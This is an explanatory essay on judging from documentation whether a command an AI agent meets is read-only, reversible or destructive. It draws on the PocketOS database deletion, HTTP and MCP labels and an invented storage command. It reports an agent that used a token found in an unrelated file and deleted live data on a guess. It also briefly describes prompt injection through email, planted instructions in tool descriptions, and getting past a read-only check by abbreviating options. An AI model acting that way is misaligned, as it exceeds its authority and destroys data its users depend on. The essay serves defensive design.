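# Judging from documentation whether an unfamiliar command is read-only, reversible or destructive

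## What has to be judged, and the terms for it

An AI agent is a program, here usually one built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions on a computer system. It runs shell commands, calls web services and edits files, and will eventually encounter a command it has never used. Someone or something must then decide whether that command only reads, makes a change the agent can undo, or destroys something permanently. The agent may decide for itself. Its operators can also place a gateway between the agent and its tools, a component that allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person. Either way, the only evidence available is often the documentation, such as a help text, a manual page or a sentence in an API reference (an API is the set of calls that one program offers to others). The question is how much can be judged from that documentation.

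### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

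By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a disk-like unit of storage, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single web request containing the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

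Crane wrote that the backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to his customers' counters to collect cars, and his customers had no record of who these people were.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to Monday. Crane complained that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that such tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token did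 not make the choice obvious.

Abdelwahab also explains that the data could be restored because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The request had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in the interface, so for more than a day only a few people at Railway, and no one at PocketOS, could reverse the deletion.

### What the documentation had said

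Railway's documentation did contain warnings, but a reader had to put them together from several pages. The page for the call itself, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, had one warning: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." It had nothing about what would happen to backups. That was on another page, *Backups*, in the middle of a closing list of caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A copy of that page from 24 February 2026, two months before the incident, already has the line. Crane said he had not been aware of it, according to Information Age, an Australian technology news site.

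A third page, Railway's guide to volumes, could have led a careful reader to judge the deletion reversible, because it described a 48-hour window for recovering a deleted volume. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had removed the wrong volume with the same API call and asked for help on Railway's forum. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban), a Railway employee answered that the window covered only deletions made by hand in the dashboard, and that the API call deleted volumes immediately.

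The API page alone was enough to classify the call as destructive, and an agent that read it and held off would have done no harm. To learn that the backups would also be deleted, the agent needed the second page and a small inference from "wiping" to "deleting". It could not have learned the most important fact, that this particular identifier belonged to live data, from any page. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging and had not read Railway's documentation. The gap in its knowledge was real, although a language model's account of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused that action.

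A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that Railway has since given API deletions the same two-day grace period as dashboard deletions. But in August 2026 the API page still had the same sentence about permanent deletion. The message the system returns after a deletion doesn't reflect this change either. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, saw a "deleted" volume still in the list, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it on a volume that was already queued for deletion. Railway explains the limits of backups plainly in at least one place, a guide to its database service, which says that "Backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself."

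### Tools, effects and side effects

A tool is any operation an agent can call, such as a shell command, a web API operation or a function on a tool server. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers describe their tools and agents call them. In July 2026 the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits, so many agents learn about tools from descriptions written by strangers.

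An effect is any change that a call makes to the world outside the caller, whether or not anyone intended it. In writing on AI safety, and below unless noted otherwise, a "side effect" is an effect that is not part of the caller's goal. Programmers use the term for any change of state, intended or not. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and deletes old log files. A programmer would call the deletion a side effect. In the AI safety sense, the deletion is not a side effect because it was part of the goal, but the loss of a log that an auditor still needed would be. Documentation that says a function has "no side effects" uses the programmers' sense.

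### Five properties that come apart

A command can have almost any mixture of at least five separate properties, which people tend to combine into one scale from harmless to dangerous.

A call is read-only if the caller requests no change of state. Fetching a web page counts as read-only even though the server may log the visit, because the visitor asked for no change. The HTTP standard, which governs requests on the web, calls such methods "safe", but a read-only call can still lead to harm. The PocketOS agent changed nothing when it opened an unrelated file and found a token in it, but the later deletion would not have happened without that read.

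An idempotent call has the same intended effect whether the agent makes it once or several times. If a connection drops and the agent cannot tell whether its request arrived, it can send an idempotent request again. But an idempotent call can still be harmful. Deleting a volume is one of the most dangerous calls an agent can make, and it is idempotent because repeating the deletion has no further effect.

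A destructive call deletes or overwrites existing state, while an additive call only adds something new. MCP makes the same distinction in its annotations, the machine-readable labels that a tool's author uses to describe its behaviour (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An additive call can still do serious harm, such as sending an email to the wrong client.

An action is reversible if the agent can afterwards restore the earlier state by means it actually has. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that hosts and supervises agents, has a separate class for effects where the system can restore the agent's own files but the outside world may already have seen the result. It lists `git push`, which sends code changes to another server, among the actions that have no undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which tests a scheme for labelling agents' actions by how well anyone can recover from them, argues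 that an undo command is not sufficient grounds for letting an agent act alone. It requires the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a recovery path that someone has verified, protection for work done in the meantime, and no irreversible effects outside the system. A recovery path is the specific sequence of actions that would restore the earlier state or make up for its loss. PocketOS failed the second requirement, because the earlier state existed but nobody at the company had the authority to restore it.

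A compensable action is one that the agent cannot reverse exactly but can make good by a further action, with known and limited effort and expense. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, which the recipient has still read. It counts unticking a box on an unsubmitted form as fully reversible, since this leaves no trace. Without the limit on effort and expense, the term would cover almost any recovery. Crane spent his Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and expected weeks more of reconciling accounts. This was a kind of recovery, but nobody could have said beforehand how much effort and expense it would take. *Can You Undo It?* has a class for difficult recovery, separate from compensation, and his Saturday's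 work seems to belong there.

The table applies the five properties to everyday operations on an ordinary system.

| Operation | Read-only? | Idempotent? | Destructive? | Reversible? | Compensable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files | yes | yes | no | nothing to restore | nothing to make good |
| Create a file | no | no, if each call makes another file | no | yes, by deleting it | no need |
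| Overwrite a file | no | yes, with the same content | yes | only from a saved earlier version | if the old content is cheap to produce again |
| Delete to trash | no | yes | yes | yes, until the trash empties | no need |
| Delete permanently | no | yes | yes | only from a separate copy | rarely at a known cost |
| Send an email | no | no | no | no | partly, by a correction |
| Refund a payment | no | no, unless the service recognises repeats | no | no | by a new charge, if the customer accepts it |

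Deleting to trash is both destructive and reversible, because "destructive" describes what the action does to the file and "reversible" describes what the agent can do next. The email and the refund destroy nothing, but the agent cannot take them back. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for letting several agents work on one system at once, treats external mail and payments as impossible to reverse. It also explains that overwriting and permanent deletion destroy the information needed to undo them, so they are reversible only if a copy exists before the command runs. For a command that drops a whole database, *CoAgent* has the tool save the database's structure and rows first.

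Operations in the two "delete" rows can also have the same name, so the verb in a command's name does not show an agent which row applies. AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* explains how a customer can get a deleted volume back if it went to a recycle bin. For the same operation at a competing provider, Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the action is destructive and "cannot be undone".

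### A command with a short help text

Real commands change from version to version, so it helps to have an invented one whose behaviour stays fixed. Suppose that a storage system comes with a program called `storectl`, and that an agent which has never used it asks for help on one of its commands:

```
storectl volume release NAME [--reclaim] [--dry-run]

Release a volume from its host.

  --reclaim    return the space to the pool
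  --dry-run    print the planned steps

See also: storectl volume attach
```

Every line of this is true. The host is the machine that currently uses the volume, and the pool is the shared disk space from which the system makes new volumes. Plain `release` disconnects the volume from the host and leaves its contents in place. `storectl volume attach` reconnects it, so the cross-reference at the bottom does point to the command that reverses the release.

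The help text omits two things. The first is that a machine often holds recent writes in a memory cache for a short time before sending them to the disk, and `release` does not wait for them. Any writes still in the cache when `release` runs are lost, and `attach` brings back the volume without them. Plain `release` is therefore fully reversible on a machine that has been idle for an hour, but on a busy database server the same command may lose the last few seconds of transactions.

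The second omission is much worse. With `--reclaim`, the system erases the volume and all its snapshots, the saved earlier versions that an administrator would normally use to recover from a mistake. `attach` then has nothing to connect, and the data is gone unless somebody has kept a copy outside the system. The help text describes this as returning space to the pool, which is an accurate account of what happens to the pool. A reader who knows storage systems might well suspect that space cannot go back into common use with someone's data still on it, but other readers will see only the mild words "release" and "return" and a reference to what looks like the opposite command.

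A judgement about `storectl` can be wrong in two ways. A miss lets a harmful action through as harmless, as would happen if `release --reclaim` were taken for a simple disconnection. Blocking plain `release` on the idle machine would be a false alarm, because that action is harmless. A gateway can avoid every miss by blocking everything, so a count of misses means little without a count of false alarms.

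### Five approaches, three disputes

There are five main approaches to a command like this. A gateway can trust the label the tool's author has given it, such as "read-only" or "destructive". A language model can read the documentation and infer the likely effects from names, options and cross-references. The agent can try the command with a preview option or on a disposable copy of the system, and see what changes. A gateway can refuse any change unless someone has shown a working way to recover from it. Or the system can measure lost options by comparing what the agent and others could achieve before the action with what they could achieve after it.

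The approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether documentation is accurate. Labels and interpretation both rely heavily on it, and Railway's API page became outdated even though its text had not changed. The second is whether reversibility is a property of the command or of the circumstances in which it runs. A label that an author assigns to `release` in advance cannot reflect what is in a host's cache. The third is what to do when the answer remains uncertain. The agent can go ahead, refuse, ask a person or look for more evidence, and the drawbacks of each choice depend partly on how often actions are actually irreversible.

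## Relying on labels such as HTTP methods and tool annotations

Of the five approaches, trusting a label requires the least work from the caller. The developer uses a fixed vocabulary to label what kind of operation it is, and callers act on that label.

### Why the author should declare

The programmer who wrote the `--reclaim` option for `storectl volume release` knows what returning space to the pool does to the snapshots, but someone reading the help has to guess. If the programmer marks the option as destructive, every caller gets the right answer. Otherwise thousands of agents make the same guess with less information than the programmer has, and some of them will guess wrong.

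A label is also easy to act on, because a gateway can check it in one line of code and get the same result every time, even for services created after the gateway. Labels also make someone responsible for errors. If a call marked read-only deletes data, whoever marked it is at fault and can correct the mistake for all callers at once.

For decades, search engines have fetched pages from millions of sites without first studying each site's code or documentation, because HTTP defines GET, the method for fetching a page, as read-only.

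### What the HTTP methods promise

Each web request begins with a method, a single word such as GET, POST or DELETE. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes the method the main indication of what the client wants, and a standard method should have the same meaning on every server. A gateway can therefore use the method to identify the kind of action requested, even when the server is unfamiliar.

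GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are the four of the HTTP standard's eight methods that it defines as safe, meaning read-only. Reasonable use of them should also cause the server no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The label covers only what the client requests, so the server may still log a safe request, even if the log eventually fills the disk and crashes the server. Selecting an advertisement is often a safe request too, although it charges the advertiser. The client didn't ask for either effect and can't be held accountable for it. Without this allowance, few requests would count as safe, because most leave some record.

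A site's developers can put an action into an address, as in `page?do=delete`. Any program that fetches the address then sends a GET request and deletes the page, even though GET is defined as a safe method. The IETF requires the site's owner to disable the action for requests that use a safe method, because automated programs will otherwise trigger it while checking links, loading pages early or building a search index.

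Six methods are idempotent: the four safe ones, PUT, which creates or replaces what is at an address, and DELETE. A proxy, a program that relays requests, must not automatically repeat a request that uses any other method. The idempotent label doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful, since it covers DELETE and also a PUT that overwrites the only copy of a document. The official list of methods, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), has one yes-or-no column for "safe" and another for "idempotent". COPY and DELETE have the same entries in both columns.

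A reader also can't tell from the DELETE method alone whether a command destroys data permanently. With DELETE, the client asks the server to remove the connection between an address and what the address leads to. The IETF standard leaves the server to decide whether to destroy the data permanently or keep it, for example in the trash. A client can even use DELETE as an undo, to remove something it has just created with PUT.

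POST is even vaguer, because it asks the server to process content by the server's own rules, which may mean submitting a form, posting to a message board, creating a record or adding to one. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume was a POST, and a request to list the company's projects through the same API would normally have been a POST too. A gateway that checked only the method could only have blocked both or allowed both.

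### Google Web Accelerator, 2005

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program meant to speed up browsing. When a user opened a page, it fetched the linked pages in advance. Safe HTTP methods are intended for this kind of automated reading.

Two days later, Jason (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reported on the weblog of the software company 37signals that users' pages were disappearing from Backpack, the company's new personal organiser. The accelerator was following every link on the page, including those that read "delete this", and ignoring the pop-up that asked "Are you sure?" Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported for the trade publication eWeek that a few users had also complained of deleted accounts.

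Many web applications had deletion links of this kind. The links had not caused problems before because search engines could not get past the login page. The accelerator, however, ran on the user's own computer and had access to the same pages as the logged-in user.

Google used another check besides the GET label. Marissa Mayer, its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because Google assumed that a link that performs an action would typically have one. She acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong.

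In the comments under the 37signals post, Ryan Tomayko argued that the developers alone were to blame because GET requests should be safe, though he conceded that Google should look out for common misuses. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, replied that the HTTP standard of the time only said that GET "should not" perform actions. That wording allows exceptions for good reasons, and many developers had considered a login page to be one. "Having a standard is not an excuse for not looking out the windows," he wrote. Another commenter pointed out that Blogger, Google's own blogging service, deleted comments through a plain link.

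In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) first defended the developers on the same grounds as Hansson, then changed his mind because GET requests that delete things are dangerous even without the accelerator. A malicious web page can make a logged-in visitor's browser send such a request. He later added that switching to POST would not prevent this attack either.

Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, accepted that a deletion should technically have a button rather than a link. The company fixed the immediate problem by using another label. The accelerator identified its advance requests in a header, a line of information sent with a request, and 37signals began refusing requests with that header within half an hour of finding the cause.

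Google Web Accelerator came back in October, and the argument resumed. In *GWA vs. RoR*, Tilkov (2005) sided with three developers who had explained why Hansson was wrong. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that deletion links were as old as the web, and that expecting anyone to repair old and largely unmaintained applications was unrealistic.

Tomayko's side had the better case on who was at fault, and the present standard, under which the site's owner "must" disable such actions, does not allow Hansson's exception. But users who had done nothing wrong had still lost their pages. Labels had also been more reliable on public pages than behind a login. Search engines had been following public links for years, so a deletion link there would soon have caused trouble and its owner would have noticed. Nothing automated had tested the labels behind the login page. An agent with a company's credentials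 now works in the same kind of place, on internal systems that only people and a few purpose-built programs have used before.

### Labels that only divide reading from writing

Some developers use POST for reading because GET puts the query in the URL, where length limits are hard to predict and the text is likely to end up in logs. Large searches are therefore often sent by POST, and someone unfamiliar with the API can't tell from the method that they only read data.

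*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) addresses this by defining a new method, QUERY, which carries its content separately from the address, as POST does, but is explicitly safe and idempotent. It became a Proposed Standard, the usual status for a newly approved internet standard, in June 2026. It is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). As with other safe methods, the server may still make some changes of its own, such as storing the results at a new address. A gateway that supports QUERY can let large searches through without treating every POST as harmless, but this doesn't help with services that still use POST for searches.

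GraphQL, a query language for web APIs that Railway uses, already includes a label of this sort in the request. Each operation is a query, which only reads; a mutation, which writes and then returns a result; or a subscription, which delivers updates over time. Clients commonly send both queries and mutations by POST to a single address, in a field named `query`, so a gateway has to examine the content to find the label. Because `volumeDelete` and `volumeCreate` are both mutations, the label would have shown a gateway that the PocketOS agent was about to change something, but only the operation's name showed that the change was a deletion. Under the GraphQL specification, queries should have no side effects, but the server's author has to ensure this when writing the code behind each query.

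Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, assigns each action in its APIs one of five access levels: List, Read, Write, Permissions management or Tagging. Creating a storage volume and deleting one are both Write, so that level doesn't separate destructive actions from others. The separate level for permissions is useful because an agent that can change permissions may be able to grant itself every other permission. Read includes fetching a stored password, so a Read action isn't necessarily harmless. AWS refuses any action that a caller's permissions don't cover, so an administrator can use the levels to restrict an agent by granting it only List and Read actions.

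Shell commands have no common label. `find` lists files, but with `-delete` it deletes them. `sed` prints an edited version of a text, but with `-i` it overwrites the original. The operating system starts all of these the same way, and a program's file contains no standard declaration of which options write. PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, comes closest to having a common label. It has a list of approved verbs, such as Get and Remove, and a preview option that authors can build into their commands.

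### The four MCP hints

MCP's designers wanted labels that would fit any tool. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal, according to Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations*, and the labels entered the protocol with the revision of 26 March 2025. A tool's author can set four yes-or-no hints in addition to a display title.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false |
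| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite, and not only add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | a repeated call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with an open range of outside parties, such as the web | true |

Every hint defaults to the worst case, so a tool with no annotations gets the most cautious treatment, and its developer has to declare it safer to get anything milder. The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only, and a tool can have both. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for web developers, marks its sample tool for deleting a user account as both destructive and idempotent, which makes it the counterpart of HTTP's DELETE.

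`readOnlyHint` is worded more strictly than HTTP's definition of "safe", because it concerns what the tool does rather than what the caller requests. Read literally, the wording excludes a tool that logs each call in its own environment. Developers who have HTTP's definition in mind will presumably label such a tool read-only anyway, so the label can mean slightly different things on two servers.

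MCP has the richest vocabulary of the schemes compared here.

| Scheme | Does it mark reading? | Does it separate deleting from creating? | Does it mark which changes are repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP methods | yes | only partly, since a POST may do either | yes |
| GraphQL operations | yes | no | no |
| AWS access levels | yes | no | no |
| MCP hints | yes | yes | yes |
| Shell commands | no | no | no |

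None of the five schemes has a label for whether anyone can reverse the change.

While Hosmer's proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they would do with it if they couldn't. Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The Model Context Protocol blog describes the outcome as a compromise. Every annotation is a hint that clients must distrust by default, and each client decides how much weight to give it based on what it knows about the server.

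Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, part of the specification, requires clients to consider tool annotations untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for one of the software development kits, is stricter. It says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

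### Proposals for more labels

In March 2026, five formal proposals for new or related annotations were open, including labels for secrets and for unsafe output. The project then set up an interest group to consider such proposals together. The group's charter, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, lists four draft proposals under discussion. The protocol's next revision came out in July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no additions or changes to the four hints.

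*Tool Resolution* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), one of the four drafts, addresses the problem that a hint covers a whole tool. The proposal, by Sam Morrow of GitHub, gives the example of `manage_files`, which can both read and delete files. The tool's developer has to mark it as destructive because it can delete files, so clients ask for confirmation even when an agent is only reading them. Under the proposal, the client first sends the server the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server returns hints for that particular call. `manage_files` with the action "read" is then marked as read-only. If a server doesn't offer this, the client uses the fixed hints.

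A label for reversibility is at an earlier stage and is not among the four drafts in the charter. Dumbris describes a community discussion from March 2026 that included a `reversibleHint`, which would separate tools with reversible effects, such as moving a file to trash, from those that delete permanently. None of the existing schemes makes this distinction.

There are good reasons to hesitate over a reversibility label. A client would use it mainly to let destructive calls through with less checking, so a wrong value would do more damage than a missing one. The maintainers ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If its usefulness depends on it being true, they want it in a part of the system that can enforce it. A reversibility label seems to fail that test. It is also unclear whose ability to undo the action the label would describe. Railway could restore PocketOS's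 volume but PocketOS could not, so an author at Railway could have defended either value.

### Labelling `storectl`

`storectl` has no label because it is a shell command. Many agents use the shell through a single tool that runs any command, and that tool's label has to cover `rm` as well as `ls`, so it doesn't help classify `storectl`.

Suppose instead that someone offers `volume release` to agents as a separate MCP tool and sets no hints. A client that follows the defaults will treat every use of it as destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with outside parties. That caution is right for `--reclaim`, but unwarranted for plain `release` on an idle machine and for `--dry-run`, which only prints a plan. An accurate label for the whole tool would hardly help, because it would have to cover `--reclaim` too.

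Morrow's proposal would let the author mark `--reclaim` as destructive and `--dry-run` as read-only. The author could get much of the same benefit today by offering one tool to release a volume and another to reclaim its space.

Plain `release` would still be hard to label. It deletes and overwrites nothing on the volume, so the author would probably mark it as non-destructive. In MCP's terms, that means the tool only adds things, which isn't true of disconnecting a volume. The label would also be wrong on a busy database server, where writes still in the host's cache could be lost. With labels per call, the MCP server could check the cache before answering, but the label would then come from inspecting the machine, not from anything the author had declared in advance.

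### Servers that lie

The `storectl` labels were at least meant to be accurate. A malicious author can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, and the maintainers acknowledge that "an untrusted server can lie."

The cautious defaults make the problem worse. A client that already assumes an unlabelled tool is destructive has no reason to change its behaviour when a tool is labelled "destructive". Only reassuring labels change its behaviour, and those are the labels that a malicious author would forge.

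The maintainers reply that hints are still useful when the client has grounds to trust the server or checks the hints against other signals. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can use the hints to decide which calls need confirmation, but the same hints from a random server on the internet are informational at best. As a further check, a policy engine, which is a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call, could block tools that reach outside parties in any session that has already read private data. Dumbris, whose article promotes a proxy for MCP servers, suggests that such a proxy could monitor what tools do and flag any tool whose annotations change between sessions. Where a guarantee is needed, the maintainers recommend sandboxes and network controls instead of hints.

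The first part of the reply is right about honesty, but honest authors also make mistakes. The developers at 37signals weren't trying to deceive anyone, yet a client that trusted them would still have deleted their customers' pages. The second part is a reason to keep hints in the protocol, although other signals provide most of the protection when the server is unknown.

Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. The maintainers' example is `search_emails`, a tool that only reads. If the agent also handles text from strangers and can send messages in the same session, an attacker's instructions hidden in one email could make the agent search the rest and send out what it finds. A client can look for such combinations only if labels show which tools access private data and which can send data out, and none of the four hints shows either.

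The easiest way to check a hint is to compare it with the rest of the tool's description. A read-only label on a tool called `delete_user` should raise suspicion, but a client can detect the mismatch only if it reads the name as well as the label.

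## Inferring effects from the documentation text

To work out what a new command does, most people read its help text rather than look for a label. If they see that a tool called `delete_user` takes a user's name, they conclude that it deletes that user. A language model can read the same text for every unfamiliar call an agent makes, which no human reviewer would have the patience to do.

### The case for reading

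People can rarely use a command without knowing its main effect, so even an author who has never thought about agents has much more reason to explain that a command deletes files than to fill in an optional label. Text can also include details that the label schemes can't express, such as how many days a trash folder keeps its contents or which command restores a file.

A reader can also compare a command's name, description, parameters and examples, because comparing them often reveals a mistake in one. If a tool is supposed to search but has a parameter for an output file, it probably writes that file. If every example in a manual makes a backup before running the command, the author probably knows of a way it can go wrong.

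*DAINFER+* (Masoudian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about Java libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call. A library's source code may be missing or too complicated to analyse, and some functions are hard to test because they run only on particular devices. The documentation is usually still available, and it has more structure than ordinary prose. In Android's `Intent` class, `getIdentifier` and `setIdentifier` share a noun, so they presumably concern the same stored value, and the verbs suggest that the first reads it and the second writes it. The declared types of the inputs and results rule out some other possibilities.

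Readers also use what they already know, so someone who knows other storage systems would be suspicious of `--reclaim`. Language models' training data includes the manuals of many such systems, so even a command missing from that data usually resembles something in it.

### Splitting the command into its forms

A careful reading starts by separating the command's argument forms, because each combination of subcommand and options can have a different effect. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of shell commands that look alike but carry very different risks. Deleting a temporary log with `rm` does little harm, while `rm -rf /bin/*` deletes the system's programs. `echo 'kill 7890'` only prints the text `kill 7890`, but if backquotes replace the quotation marks, the shell runs `kill` and ends process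 7890.

The safest approach is to classify a command by its most harmful form and make exceptions only for forms that the documentation shows to be milder. *Can You Undo It?* follows this approach. Its rules make no exception for database queries that begin with SELECT, which normally only read data, because they can call functions that write. During a review of the scheme's ratings, an AI proposed the safest class for a tool that searches a web page, having overlooked an option to write output to a file.

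The list of forms should include every spelling of an option. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let attackers get past its check for read-only commands, for example by abbreviating options.

### Listing what each form reads and writes

For each form of the command, the reader then lists everything it reads and everything it changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, call such a list a footprint. Every tool in the simulated office and shop they built comes with a declared footprint. Updating a calendar event, for example, reads and writes that event, while searching the calendar reads all events. If an argument is still unknown, the footprint covers everything that argument could refer to. But someone reading ordinary documentation has to reconstruct the footprint.

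A list of what a command affects starts with the object the command names. The reader should also ask what the system stores in that object, what depends on it, and whether the command sends a message or moves money. For example, someone who listed "the volume" for Railway's `volumeDelete` and then looked up what Railway keeps in a volume would have had a reason to open the page on backups.

### Interpreting the verbs

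Verbs are often the best clue to the kind of effect. "Insert" and "push" usually mean adding, "get" and "look" mean reading, and "remove" means deleting. But one sentence can describe two effects. For example, the Java method `Stack.pop` removes the top object from a stack and returns it to the caller. According to Masoudian and colleagues, a language model may detect the removal but not the return. The return matters for reversibility because a caller who still has the object can push it back. The reader should break each sentence into single actions before classifying them.

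Verbs such as "release", "prune" and "reclaim" sound like tidying up because they describe what the user gains and leave out what is lost. In Git, a program that keeps the history of code, `prune` deletes stored objects that nothing refers to any more. `clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track, which may include work that exists nowhere else. A command can only free space that something was occupying, so it helps to check what happens to whatever was there.

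### Looking for signs of danger and recovery

An explicit warning, like the one on Railway's API page, answers much of the question. Without one, the reader must rely on weaker signs. An option called `--force` or `--yes` suggests that the author expected people to hesitate. A command that needs only read permission probably can't write, if the system enforces its permissions. A retention period means that the system keeps deleted items for a while, but the reader should check that it covers the deletion method in question. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's retention period didn't cover the method used.

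A companion command such as `restore`, `undelete` or `attach` suggests that the original command is reversible. The reader should check the companion's own page for its requirements, because a restore command that works from a snapshot is no help if the original command deletes snapshots.

The documentation may also come from someone with bad intentions. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks agents' calls that are hard to reverse, uses a model to draft notes on reversibility from a tool's description. The prompt instructs the model to treat the description as untrusted and ignore anything in it that looks like guidance on the correct answer. This offers some protection against planted instructions but does not protect against a false description.

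### Recording silence as unknown

If the help doesn't mention backups, the reader should record the effect on backups as "unknown" rather than "none", because missing information is weak evidence of safety. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of 1,000 repositories from MCP's official registry of tool servers. They estimated that 70 per cent of destructive tools had neither a confirmation step nor a label marking them as destructive. The margin of error is wide, from 43 to 88 per cent, and their definition of "destructive" also covers sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Even so, dangerous tools clearly often lack warnings.

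To find candidates, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flagged tools by their verbs, descriptions, labels and confirmation steps. In 40 repositories where they listed every tool, the program failed to flag 83 per cent of the destructive ones, presumably in part because it did not detect some tools at all. A language model reads for meaning and should do better than a search for particular words, but it would fail in the same way if it took the absence of alarming words as evidence of safety.

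For each form of the command, the reading produces a class, the passage that supports it and the questions that remain open. In *POLAR*, a critic used for comparison returns only a one-word verdict, which leaves nothing to check. With the passage, a person or another program can check the original to see whether it supports the class, and the open questions show where to look next.

### Reading the help for `storectl`

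The help text for `storectl volume release` has two options, which makes four forms.

| Form | Class | Supporting passage | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `release NAME --dry-run` | probably read-only | "print the planned steps" | Does the preview really change nothing? |
| `release NAME --reclaim --dry-run` | probably read-only | the same | Does `--dry-run` also hold back `--reclaim`? |
| `release NAME` | changes state, probably reversible | "Release a volume from its host" and the reference to `attach` | Does `attach` restore everything? What happens to programs using the volume? |
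| `release NAME --reclaim` | probably destructive, no known way back | "return the space to the pool" | What happens to the contents? Are there snapshots, and do they survive? |

The procedure gives the right answer for the most dangerous form of the command. If new volumes are to use the space, the old data must be erased at once or overwritten later, and nothing in the help suggests that `attach` could reconnect the old volume. This inference could be wrong, since the designers might have kept the contents for a week before reusing the space. But the help doesn't mention such a delay, so a careful reader won't count on it. Whether the snapshots are lost remains an open question, because the help doesn't give enough information to answer it.

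The procedure works less well for plain `release` because the help has no information about memory or unfinished writes. An experienced administrator might raise a question about them from knowledge of other systems, but rereading the help would not answer it. Even if the help described the cache, the reader would still have to inspect the host to find out whether any writes are waiting there. On the busy database server, "probably reversible" is therefore wrong unless someone follows up the open question before running the command.

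### Valid, malicious or irreversible

Published tests of how well models judge commands mostly measure whether a command is valid or malicious, not whether it is reversible. A command is valid if the program accepts it and it does the job, and malicious if it serves an attacker. Neither property determines whether anyone can undo it. For example, an administrator who runs `release --reclaim` on an old test volume is using a valid command and means no harm, but the effect is permanent. Printing a file of passwords is also valid, and malicious when an attacker does it, but it changes nothing on the system.

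Research on documentation for agents has concentrated on validity. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) examines the documentation of 24,955 tools for the kinds of information it contains. It then varies the documentation of 26 office tools and compares how often agents built on three language models complete their tasks. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) starts with poorly documented tools and has agents improve the documentation by observing what happens when they use the tools. Both papers concern whether better documentation makes agents more successful, but an agent can complete its task and still be wrong about whether its actions were reversible.

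### Checking shell commands for danger

Liu and colleagues' system, CARE, examines a shell command just before an agent runs it. CARE first puts the command into a standard form, which removes simple disguises. It then gives the command four scores, for its structure, its program and options, the files it touches and its resemblance to known risky patterns. CARE allows the command if the weighted sum of these scores is below 0.15 and blocks it if the sum is 0.35 or above. Between those thresholds, it blocks the commands with the strongest evidence against them and passes the rest to a language model.

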